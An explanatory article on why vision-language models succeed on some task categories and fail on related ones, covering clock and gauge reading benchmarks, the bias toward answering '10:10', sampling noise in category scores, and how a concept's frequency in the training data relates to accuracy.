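# Uneven capability profiles in vision-language models: why a model can succeed on some categories of a task and fail on closely related ones

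## What an uneven capability profile is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about pictures. Their accuracy often varies sharply between kinds of question that look equally easy to a person. A model may correctly read a clock showing 10:10 but misread one showing 7:40, or name every object on a table but miscount them. A capability profile lists a model's accuracy on each kind of question, and it is uneven when accuracy varies in this way.

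### How a VLM works

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on VLMs, divides them into three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many encoders cut the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and make one vector from each. They then mix information between the vectors so that each also reflects the rest of the scene. The connector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

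A language model estimates p(next token | earlier tokens), the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. A vision-language model (VLM) estimates p(next token | earlier tokens, image). Both the text and the image shape the answer, but the formula doesn't specify how much influence the image has.

The connector can be as simple as a single matrix W, as in LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Multiplying the encoder's image vectors Z by W gives vectors H = W·Z of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The Qwen team's more recent design, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), uses a small two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one. Other designs let the language model use the image vectors at several layers, or have no separate vision encoder. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025),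 in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, call the design with a separate encoder dominant.

Developers usually begin with a vision encoder and a language model that already work separately. They first train the connector on images with captions, leaving the other two parts unchanged. They then do instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions about images and their answers. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compares several VLMs that share this sequence but differ in nearly everything else, including which parts change during the second stage. One was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs and then 665,000 instruction examples. In another, the language model's weights stayed fixed throughout image training.

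Current systems extend the recipe. The Qwen team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images, and then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more. The team then trained the model on worked solutions, had it imitate stronger models, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some developers now introduce images while the language model is still learning language. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), this could link images and language more tightly, but it needs much more image-text data and can make early training unstable.

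A model may do poorly on one kind of question because the training captions seldom mention what the question is about, because the image encoder doesn't represent it clearly, or because the language model doesn't use the information even when it arrives intact.

### CLIP

Much of the research on VLMs relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP often supplies a VLM's vision encoder, and researchers also test it on its own for comparison. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

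CLIP learns to match images with captions, but not to write captions. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Each training step uses N image-text pairs, where N is 32,768. Combining every image with every text gives N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training pushes the vectors of the real pairs closer together and those of the other N² − N pairings further apart.

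That is enough to classify images. To identify a fish, a researcher writes "a photo of a salmon", "a photo of a catfish" and so on, and picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's. A VLM replies in words instead. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) gave their VLMs a list of candidate names and checked whether the reply contained the correct one. CLIP returns scores and no text, so it is not a VLM as defined here.

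CLIP's own profile was uneven. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP, with no task-specific training, to a simple classifier trained on each dataset's labelled examples using features from an older image model. CLIP scored higher on 16 of 27 datasets. It led by more than 20 points on car models and types of food, but trailed by more than 10 on flower species and aircraft models. Some of that spread reflects the older model's own strengths and gaps. Reading shows CLIP's unevenness more clearly. CLIP did well on digitally rendered text but identified only 88 percent of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a basic classifier working from raw pixels.

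### Categories, scores and profiles

A category is a subset of a task's questions that share a subject or a skill, such as all the questions about owls in a test of animal photographs. Researchers mostly take their categories from the labels that come with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. In *On the Limits of Scale*, for example, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) use the skill "Jigsaw" from one benchmark and the subject "Organic Chemistry" from another. Labels can be too coarse. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried out 500 simple questions in five broad areas, found that single questions often required several skills, and replaced the areas with 23 narrower categories.

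An aggregate score is one number that averages results over many questions or categories. The table shows results for two invented models on an invented test with 100 questions in each category.

| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming animals | 96% | 84% |
| Reading signs | 94% | 81% |
| Counting objects | 82% | 78% |
| Reading clocks | 48% | 77% |
| **Aggregate score** | **80%** | **80%** |

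Each column, excluding the last row, is a capability profile. The aggregate scores are equal, but Model B is the better choice for reading clocks.

When a few categories in a dataset appear very often and many others each appear rarely, the rare ones are called the long tail. For example, if 7,000 of 10,000 animal photographs show cats and dogs and the other 3,000 are spread over 600 species, those 600 species are the long tail, with about five photographs each. The Qwen team says the real-world things in its training data are distributed this way.

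A model family is a set of models released under one name in several sizes or variants. An invented "Heron" family might consist of Heron-2B, Heron-8B and Heron-30B, where the number gives the billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Saxena and colleagues warn that family members can differ in their language model, vision encoder, training data and other respects, so they may not be one design at different scales. In Qwen3-VL, for example, the 2B and 4B models have a vision encoder of 300 million parameters, while the larger ones by default have one of 400 million. Moving from the 4B to the 8B model therefore changes the encoder as well as the language model.

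All these accuracies depend on how many attempts a model gets, because a VLM can answer the same question differently each time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate it. Collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

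where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no correct attempt. Its counterpart pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a model reads a thermometer six times and gets it right three times. Pass@1 is 0.5. For two attempts there are 15 possible draws, three of them all wrong and three all right, so pass@2 is 0.8 and pass^2 is 0.2. The same six answers can support a claim that the model can read the thermometer and a claim that nobody should depend on it. (The obvious shortcut of putting the observed accuracy into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.75 for pass@2. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.)

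### Three meanings of "closely related"

An uneven profile is puzzling because the model succeeds at one thing and fails at something closely related. Researchers apply this idea to three different comparisons, and a gap means something different in each.

A model can succeed on one category of a task and fail on another, even when both require the same procedure. To read a clock at either 10:10 or 7:40, a model has to find the hands, tell them apart, and convert their angles into a time. A gap in accuracy between the two suggests that the model lacks a procedure covering the whole task, or that its training contained far more examples of one than of the other. CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits is a gap of this kind.

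A model can succeed at one skill and fail at another on the same kind of image. For example, it might identify the fruit in a photograph of seven oranges but miscount them. Because the photograph is the same, a blurred image or an unfamiliar subject is a poor explanation, and the cause has to involve the skill. Perhaps the encoder's vectors represent the identity of objects better than their number, or perhaps the language model cannot extract the number. Published comparisons rarely isolate the skill this well. CLIP scored 99.3 percent on one set of everyday object photographs and was weak at counting, but the counting test used computer-generated scenes, so both the skill and the type of image differed.

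Kelly and colleagues wrote groups of four questions, each consisting of an original and three variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter the layout of the image. They require the same skill and are equally difficult, though the correct answer may change. If a model solves three of the four questions, a missing skill is unlikely to explain its failure on the fourth. Chance variation between attempts is then a serious alternative explanation, so pass@k and pass^k matter most when comparing results within these groups.

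Evidence about one comparison does not carry over to another. For example, a model could give the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question about a clock showing 7:40.

### When a profile counts as uneven

No model scores exactly the same in every category, so different scores alone don't make a profile uneven. The gaps have to be larger than sampling noise, the variation that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. For a true accuracy p and n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the measured accuracy will usually fall within two standard errors of the true one. At 80 percent accuracy, two standard errors are about 18 percentage points with 20 questions and about 2.5 with 1,000. Saxena and colleagues make the same point by comparing two models, where a net difference of five questions is a gap of 25 points in a category of 20 questions and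 0.45 points in a category of 1,109.

Searching through many small categories makes it easier to mistake chance differences for an uneven profile. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent in every category and it is tested on 30 categories of 20 questions each, on average about one category will score 60 percent or lower and about two will score 95 percent or higher. Reporting only those three would wrongly suggest that the model's profile is uneven.

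Kelly and colleagues' results include both a gap that may be sampling noise and one that probably isn't. They score a model by the chance that it gets all four questions in a group right on four attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 88.9 percent on reasoning and language. The second score is based on 18 groups, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 72.2 to 100, so the difference may be due to chance. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 93.3 percent on the mathematical questions (interval 85.0 to 100) and 47.9 percent on vision (34.9 to 60.6). These intervals do not overlap, so sampling noise does not plausibly explain the difference.

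A gap that passes this check may still be unremarkable, because some questions are harder for everyone. Radford and colleagues had five people sort 3,669 pet photographs into 37 breeds and found that the breeds CLIP found hardest tended to be hard for people too. They suspected that mislabelled and unusual pictures made these breeds harder for both. A profile is uneven in the sense that needs explaining only if the model struggles with different categories than people do.

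*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" for this kind of mismatch. In its experiment, the language model GPT-4 helped management consultants with some tasks but misled them on another that seemed about as difficult. The later journal version defines jaggedness by comparison with "expectations based on human capabilities". The tasks involved business analysis and writing, and none required interpreting images.

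Expectations about what people find easy are a weaker standard than measurements. Kelly and colleagues wrote 315 questions that they judged easy for anyone, then had four people answer each one. They discarded 64 questions, about a fifth, because fewer than three of the four people answered them correctly. The categories that people found hardest were often easy for the models.

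## Reading clocks and dials

Analog clocks are easy for people to read but hard for VLMs. In September 2025, Alek Safar gave ClockBench, a new set of clock questions, to five people and 11 VLMs. The people read 89.1 percent of the clocks correctly and the best model 13.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Clocks are also useful for experiments because a program can draw one showing any time, label it exactly, and change one feature without changing the others.

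### The steps, and where models go wrong

Reading a clock takes four steps: finding the hands, telling them apart, judging their angles, and combining the angles into a time. In degrees clockwise from 12, the hands at h hours and m minutes stand at

hour hand = 30h + m/2

minute hand = 6m

where 12 o'clock counts as h = 0. At 10:10 the hour hand stands at 305 degrees and the minute hand at 60. At 7:40 they stand at 230 and 240 degrees, so they nearly overlap. A model that reads 10:10 and misreads 7:40 may therefore be failing partly because the picture is harder. A fairer comparison for 10:10 is 1:50, its exact mirror image.

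Errors at different steps change the answer by very different amounts. Misjudging the minute hand by 6 degrees shifts the reading by one minute. A small error in the hour hand usually has no effect, but near a numeral it can shift the reading by an hour. At 6:50 the hour hand is 5 degrees short of the 7, and anyone who takes it to be past the 7 will answer 7:50. Mixing up the hands causes a larger error, so that a clock showing 2:35 reads as about 7:13. A careful reader could catch this mistake, because at 7:13 the hour hand would stand at about 216 degrees and here it stands at 210, but that requires judging angles precisely.

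Models can usually find the hands. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, tested 18 VLMs on many kinds of measuring instrument and found that they generally identified the instrument, its pointer's location and its units. Clutter from extra hands doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025), in *Lost in Time*, tested seven models on 62 clock images in six styles. The models did no better on clocks without a second hand, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*.

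Telling the hands apart is a bigger problem. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) drew clocks with hour, minute and second hands and showed them to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Its answers were off by an average of just under four minutes on 150 ordinary clocks, but by 62 minutes on clocks with thinner hands that ended in arrowheads.

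Most of that increase came from clocks on which GPT-4.1 confused the hands. It did this on 45 of the 150 altered clocks, where it was off by 2.8 hours on average. It told the hands apart on another 99 and was off by about 15 minutes on those. Fu and colleagues could not classify the remaining six. The 45 clocks account for about 84 percent of the total error in the two classified groups. GPT-4.1 never confused the hands on the ordinary clocks. Fu and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on thickness to tell which hand was which.

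The altered hands also made angles harder to judge. On ordinary clocks, GPT-4.1 misjudged the hour hand by 2.4 degrees and the minute hand by 1.6. On altered clocks without a mix-up, the errors were 7.3 and 5.8 degrees. To test whether the new shape was hard to see, Fu and colleagues drew dials with only an hour hand and asked which of the 60 tick marks it pointed to. The error was 6.5 degrees for a normal hand and 8.1 for an altered one. They concluded from this small difference that the shape explains little of the added error, and that uncertainty about one part of the clock makes the model judge the rest less accurately. The test supports this only weakly, because GPT-4.1 did worse on a lone normal hand than on the same kind of hand in a full clock. Naming a tick on a one-handed dial may be an unfamiliar question.

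Safar also asked models to add time to what a clock showed, turn one of its hands, or convert the time to another zone. According to The Decoder, models that had read the clock correctly almost always got these questions right. But the questions start from a time the model has already read, so they don't test whether it can convert the angles of the two hands into hours and minutes.

### ClockBench scores since 2025

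ClockBench has 180 clocks, five for each of 36 clock faces, and four questions per clock, for a total of 720 questions. The faces differ in numerals, orientation, background and other features, and some are mirror images of a normal dial. In the original set, 37 clocks showed impossible times. For the reading question, a model must say whether the time is valid and, if it is, report everything on the face, including any date. Safar allowed wider margins on some clocks, such as those with only an hour hand, and keeps the full set private so that developers cannot train on it.

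At launch, the best model had a median error of one hour and the weakest about three hours, which is what random guessing produces on a 12-hour dial. When people erred, they were typically off by three minutes. Models correctly read only 3.2 percent of the clocks with Roman numerals. A model working purely from the angles of the hands wouldn't need to read the numerals on an upright dial, because they are in the usual places whatever their style. The low score suggests that models depend on a familiar overall look, though faces with Roman numerals may also be unusual in other ways.

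Scores then rose quickly. In March 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, scored 50.6 percent, compared with about 90 percent for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By mid-September, GPT-5.6 Sol Max led with 66.7 percent, as Illingworth reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

Part of the rise probably comes from a change in the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro led at launch with 13.3 percent but has 18.9 percent on a later ClockBench leaderboard. The launch scores fit a total of 143 clocks, the number that showed a possible time, while the later scores fit a total of 180. Safar may have replaced the impossible clocks or changed how he scored them. The gain over the year is still about 48 points when measured from 18.9 percent.

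A high general ranking did not guarantee a good clock score. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the answers they prefer, but it read only 8.9 percent of the ClockBench clocks correctly. Stanford HAI also cites *Lost in Time*, in which OpenAI's o1 had the best score of seven models on questions about pictures of calendars, at 80 percent. On clocks, o1 scored 4.8 percent, and the best model, Gemini 2.0, scored 22.6 percent.

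### Clocks among other instruments

MeasureBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, shows whether clocks are unusual among measuring instruments. It contains 1,272 photographs of 26 kinds of instrument and 1,170 computer-drawn images. An answer is correct if the value falls within an accepted interval and the unit is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models.

| Type of instrument | Gemini 2.5 Pro, photographs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, drawn | GPT-5, photographs | GPT-5, drawn |
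|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital display | 80.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 48.3 |
| Dial with pointers | 31.5 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 9.7 |
| Straight scale, such as a ruler | 21.9 | 40.0 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| Combination of types | 3.8 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Both models did far better on digital displays, which only require them to read text, and they could also name units. On the photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.2 percent of units right but only 30.7 percent of values. The difficult step is therefore turning the position of a pointer or mark into a number, which clocks, pressure gauges, rulers and measuring cylinders all require.

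Lin and colleagues found that clocks and water meters, which have several needles, were generally harder to read than dials with one needle and few tick marks, such as speedometers. Models may confuse the needles, but the result could also arise because each extra needle adds another chance of error. If a model read each needle correctly 60 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would read every needle correctly on 36 percent of two-needle dials and about 8 percent of five-needle dials.

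The mix of instruments may also explain why the table shows higher scores for dials than for straight scales in photographs, but the reverse in drawn images. The published percentages imply 118 photographed clocks and 270 drawn ones, so clocks make up about a sixth of the photographed dials and more than a third of the drawn dials. That larger share would pull down the score for drawn dials.

Step-by-step instructions hardly helped the models. When Lin and colleagues added them for each kind of instrument, accuracy on the photographs rose by 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.1 for GPT-5. In one example, three models correctly described how to read an electricity meter with five small dials, then misread almost every pointer. Letting models reason at length before answering also made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

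### The 10:10 answer

Many of the wrong answers about clocks in MeasureBench are "10:10". Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, gave that answer for 86 of the 118 clock photographs (73 percent), GPT-5 for 20 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 for 26 percent, although Lin and colleagues had avoided photographs of clocks showing that time. They also drew synthetic clocks with evenly distributed times, so about one in 720 should show 10:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that answer for half of the synthetic clocks.

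Lin and colleagues suggest that models' bias toward 10:10 comes from product photographs. Cazzaniga (2026) reports in *It's Always 10:10* that advertisers usually set clocks and watches to that time, and that experiments have linked the pose to a more positive response to the product. If most clocks in a model's training images show 10:10, the model can often give the right answer without using the hands. Fu and colleagues also illustrate the bias with clock pictures from an internet search. None of these studies counted the times shown in a model's training data, so the explanation is plausible but the evidence for it is indirect.

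A training experiment by Lin and colleagues provides some support. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B further with reinforcement learning (reinforcement fine-tuning) on 3,900 drawn instruments, with evenly distributed times on the clocks. The share of "10:10" answers on clock photographs fell from 23.73 to 3.39 percent, or from 28 photographs to four. This shows that the habit is easy to weaken, but it is less informative about the habit's origin. The reward went mainly to correct readings, and "10:10" was almost never correct, so the training would have discouraged that answer wherever it came from.

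Answering "10:10" less often also does not mean that a model reads clocks well. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave that answer for one clock photograph out of 118, but it scored 12.1 percent on photographed dials, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 12.2 percent. The habit seems to be what some models fall back on when they cannot read the hands, rather than the reason they cannot read them.

On other instruments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave round values such as 10 and 20 far more often than they actually appeared. Reinforcement fine-tuning reduced this bias too. Round numbers are common in all kinds of text, which can explain the bias without an advertising convention.

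### Drawing clocks

Image generators, which aren't VLMs as defined here because they produce pictures from text, are also biased toward 10:10. Cazzaniga asked 52 generators for pictures of three clocks without mentioning a time. In 67 percent of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10. He then asked 20 current generators for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34 percent of the pictures, and all three still showed 10:10 in 21 percent.

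Describing the position of each hand in words gave no improvement, but attaching a simple drawing of the three dials raised the share of fully correct pictures to 75 percent. One generator, MAI Image 2.5, drew every clock at 10:10 from text alone, but got all nine of its pictures right with the drawing attached. However, two of OpenAI's generators drew every requested time from text alone. Cazzaniga notes that his experiment measures how hard the bias toward 10:10 is to change and does not identify its origin.

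Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, built a generator that more reliably draws clocks showing a requested time. They checked its pictures with two recent VLMs, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and a small program that only reads clocks, so the paper also tests how the VLMs read clocks.

For times on the quarter hour, GPT-5.6 read the requested time in 71.8 percent of the pictures, Claude Opus 5 in 63.1 percent and the clock-reading program in 77.7 percent. For times whose minutes are not a multiple of five, such as 4:23, GPT-5.6 fell to 50.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 to 46.7 percent, while the program stayed at 77.6 percent. Worse pictures should have lowered the program's figure too, so the more likely explanation is that the VLMs read round times better than other times. The scoring allowed an error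 of only one minute on the minute hand, so a VLM that rounded to the nearest five minutes would do well on quarter hours and fail on many of the other times. The people who checked the pictures saw only quarter-hour requests, so their readings can't test this explanation.

### Training on synthetic clocks

If models misread clocks because they have seen too few different times, training them on clocks set to every possible time should help. Fu and colleagues tried this first with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Before fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), its answers on their drawn clocks were scattered across the dial. Afterward, most were close to the correct time on drawn clocks it had not seen. Missing examples were therefore a large part of the problem for ordinary clocks.

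Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on ordinary drawn clocks, on dials distorted like the clocks in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and on clocks with thin arrow hands. The model read the ordinary clocks fairly well. They then fine-tuned it on 300 new images from each set and repeated the test.

| Drawn clocks | Average error before | Average error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 85% |
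| Bent dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes | 43% |
| Thin arrow hands | 62 minutes | 48 minutes | 22% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned patterns from its training images rather than how to tell the time. The results on bent dials and arrow hands do show that its skill was narrow. But the fine-tuning included images of both, so the remaining errors cannot clearly show whether training on ordinary clocks teaches a model to read unusual ones. They show that equal numbers of new examples brought unequal gains. GPT-4.1 had probably seen many more ordinary clocks beforehand, and 300 examples of an unfamiliar hand may be too few. Confusion between the hands was especially hard to correct. On the 45 clocks where the model had made this mistake, its average error fell only from 2.8 hours to 2.2.

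A later version of the study used 5,000 drawn clocks. According to Stanford HAI, models improved on familiar styles but failed on real photographs and on clocks with features such as bent dials or thinner hands. Stanford HAI infers that the difficulty has less to do with training data than with how models combine several visual cues. That inference relies on the finding that confusing the hands and misjudging angles occur together, but this could also be because both errors are more common on unfamiliar clocks.

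In *It's About Time*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2022) trained a dedicated clock reader on synthetic images, and it read real clocks with good accuracy. Güzelant and colleagues later used this program as a checker. One part of the program straightens the image of the dial, and another picks one of the 720 possible times. A VLM has no component built for reading clocks and has to learn the skill alongside everything else.

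Training on drawn instruments can also help or hurt a model's reading of real ones, depending on the training method. Lin and colleagues used the same set of drawn instruments to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B in different ways. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised its accuracy on drawn instruments from 10.9 to 35.2 percent and on photographs from 14.6 to 19.7 percent. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the answers it is given, raised accuracy on drawn instruments to 29.7 percent but lowered it on photographs to 12.5 percent. When the supervised examples also included written explanations, accuracy on photographs fell to 8.8 percent. Reinforcement fine-tuning helped most on simple instruments, such as dials with one needle.

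### What more examples do not explain

Güzelant and colleagues' work on drawing clocks suggests that a good spread of examples may not be enough if the model receives the time in a poor format. They assembled 10,406 clock pictures covering 712 of the 720 possible times, with fewer pictures of 10:10 than of the average time. When they fine-tuned an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on clock pictures with the time written as text, it still drew the requested time in less than 1 percent of cases. They then trained the generator to use the sine and cosine of each hand's angle instead of the written time. Accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 percent, depending on which program read the clocks. The result doesn't transfer directly to clock reading, which goes from image to text, but it raises the possibility that a VLM's vectors describe angles in a form the language model can't easily use.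 In that case, adding more clock pictures would bring only limited improvement.

Missing examples are also a poor explanation for gaps between variants of one model family, which usually share much of their training. On the later ClockBench leaderboard, Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct scored 39.4 percent, while Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 14.4. With 180 clocks, two standard errors are about 7 points for the higher score and 5 for the lower, so the 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's models show a similar gap, with 32.8 percent for GPT-5 Chat and 11.1 percent for GPT-5 High. Long reasoning may interfere with reading a clock, but not in every case. On MeasureBench, turning reasoning on or off made little difference to most of the models that Lin and colleagues compared, and GPT-5.4 later led ClockBench with its reasoning set to high.

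## How often a category appears in the training data

Developers collect most of their image-text pairs from the web, which has far more photographs of dogs than of any one species of snake. Models may do badly on some categories because they saw few examples. This explanation is still a guess for the 10:10 bias in clock reading, but researchers have counted the examples for objects. A concept's pretraining frequency is how often it appears in the images or captions of a model's first training data.

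### How researchers count

The quickest way to count how often a category appears is to search the captions. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, reduced caption words to their dictionary forms and built an index from each word to the captions containing it. For a name with several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them. A caption about a snake on a road at night would therefore count as a night snake. Words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", also inflate the count.

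A category appears less often in the training data when captions leave it out, even if the pictures show it, and captions leave out some categories more than others. In LAION, a large public collection of web images, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of captions, according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), while captions seldom mention relations such as before and after.

A second method is to count concepts in the images themselves. Udandarao and colleagues used RAM++, a model that estimates the probability that each concept on a list appears in a picture. They counted a concept as present only if its probability was at least 0.7, choosing to miss some real examples to avoid false ones. A tagging model may also make more mistakes on rare concepts, which matter most in these studies.

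The main results include an image-text pair in a concept's count only if both the caption and the image match the concept. In LAION-400M, a version of LAION with 400 million pairs, the image and caption had none of the listed concepts in common in 5.3 percent of pairs. The same was true of 36.5 percent of pairs in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr. Checking 200 pairs from each dataset by hand gave similar figures, 7 and 40.5 percent.

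One thing can have several names, so Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, used ChatGPT to list synonyms for each concept and collected every caption containing any of them. They then used Llama 2 to check each caption against a definition of the concept and discard false matches, such as "tiger shark" for the animal tiger. Including synonyms can change a count greatly, since "ATM" is about ten times as common in LAION as "cash machine".

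The researchers adjusted the definitions until more than 85 percent of a small sample of the captions they kept were correct matches. This check limits false matches but doesn't measure how many real examples the search missed. The method also misses anything visible in an image that its caption doesn't mention.

### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of 34 models on 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. The models had learned from five datasets of between 3 million and 400 million image-text pairs. Ten were CLIP models and 24 were image generators, so none was a VLM. Across models and tasks, performance rose in roughly equal steps each time a concept became ten times as common. For classification, the relation is

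accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(f)

where f is the number of matching image-text pairs in the training data, a is the predicted accuracy for a concept with one such pair, and b is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase. The gain is the same wherever the increase starts, because log₁₀(10f) = log₁₀(f) + 1.

The table shows the average accuracy of two CLIP models with the same design (ViT-B/16). One was trained on CC-12M, a dataset of about 12 million pairs, and the other on LAION-400M.

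| Matching pairs per concept | Trained on CC-12M | Trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1 to 10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10 to 100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

A straight line fitted to the last four rows of the CC-12M column, with each range placed at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale, has a of about 18.5 and b of about 10.8. The predicted accuracies are then

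100 pairs: 18.5 + 10.8 × 2 = 40.1 percent

1,000 pairs: 18.5 + 10.8 × 3 = 50.9 percent

10,000 pairs: 18.5 + 10.8 × 4 = 61.7 percent

The first 10.8-point gain takes 900 more pairs, and the second takes 9,000 more. Doubling the number of pairs adds only about 3 points. This is why Udandarao and colleagues say that models need exponentially more data for linear improvement. The line describes only the range they measured. Extending it to 100 percent would require about 35 million pairs for one concept, nearly three times as many as the whole dataset contains.

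The line for LAION-400M is flatter, with b of about 6, and starts much higher. A concept with 10 to 100 matching pairs reaches 57 percent accuracy in the LAION-400M model and 32 percent in the other. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the rest of the dataset as well as on the number of examples of a concept.

The row for zero pairs is the other complication, because the LAION-400M model does about as well on those concepts as on concepts with one to ten pairs. It may recognise some of them from related concepts, but the strict matching probably also missed real examples. Udandarao and colleagues left zero-count concepts out of their main analysis for that reason. Low counts, such as three or 30, may not mean much.

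They also tested other explanations for the pattern. A dataset with many images of a concept is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images, so they examined a model trained on LAION data without the 50 million image-caption pairs most similar to the test images. Its accuracy was much lower, but the log-linear pattern remained. The pattern also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs, and when they counted concepts using only captions or only images. None of these controls shows whether rare concepts are also harder to recognise.

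In the two smallest datasets, accuracy dipped slightly for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because very common names are often ambiguous, like "watch", or too broad, like "dog" in a test that also lists individual breeds.

### Testing rare concepts

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The datasets also largely agreed on which concepts were common, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although their makers had collected and filtered them differently. Many concepts remain rare even when developers try to balance the data. MetaCLIP's developers collected images for a long list of search phrases and kept at most 20,000 per phrase. Parashar and colleagues examined the published statistics and found that phrases had about 1,200 images on average, and more than half had fewer than 50.

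Udandarao and colleagues tested rare concepts directly by building "Let It Wag!", a set of 130,000 images spread evenly over 290 of the rarest concepts in their list. They downloaded pictures posted after January 2023, to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. They then compared 40 CLIP models' accuracy on this set with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object.

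Every model did worse on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. The largest OpenAI CLIP model tested scored 75.5 percent on ImageNet and 45.3 percent on "Let It Wag!". The model that did best on the rare concepts scored 83.4 percent on ImageNet and 71.9 percent on "Let It Wag!". Among the more capable models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrows as models improve.

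The test shows that models do badly on rare concepts, but it doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. The drop is more striking because guessing should be easier with 290 options than with 1,000. However, many of the 290 are birds, snakes and aircraft that closely resemble one another. A person with no special knowledge would also find it harder to tell a Cassin's finch from other finches than to recognise a laptop.

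Parashar and colleagues found the same pattern within ImageNet. CLIP averages 60 to 80 percent accuracy there but scores below 10 percent on more than ten concepts, including the night snake. They also split the concepts in nine test sets into the rarest fifth and the rest. The table shows the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M for seven of these sets.

| Test set | More common concepts | Rarest fifth |
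|---|---|---|
| Birds | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Flowers | 70.0% | 50.6% |
| Aircraft | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Pets | 87.4% | 83.5% |
| Textures | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Food | 80.4% | 82.5% |

Frequency predicts accuracy fairly well on average, but how well depends on the categories. The accuracy gap between common and rare categories is large for birds and flowers, small for pets, and absent for food and textures. Rare dishes may look more distinctive than rare birds, or "rare" may mean something different for food, since the split is relative to each test set. For textures, Parashar and colleagues attribute the missing gap to the labels. The test treats "dotted" and "polka dotted" as different answers, for example, although every polka-dotted surface is dotted. With aircraft, by contrast, even the more common types are very hard for CLIP.

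### Recent evidence from VLMs

Developers of current VLMs rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers usually have to estimate how often a concept appears in it by counting in public web datasets. These counts agree across datasets, which suggests that they are a reasonable guide to other web data, and CLIP models trained on private data do perform poorly on the same kinds of rare concept. The counts are a weaker guide for a VLM that is also trained on rewritten captions, synthetic images and worked solutions.

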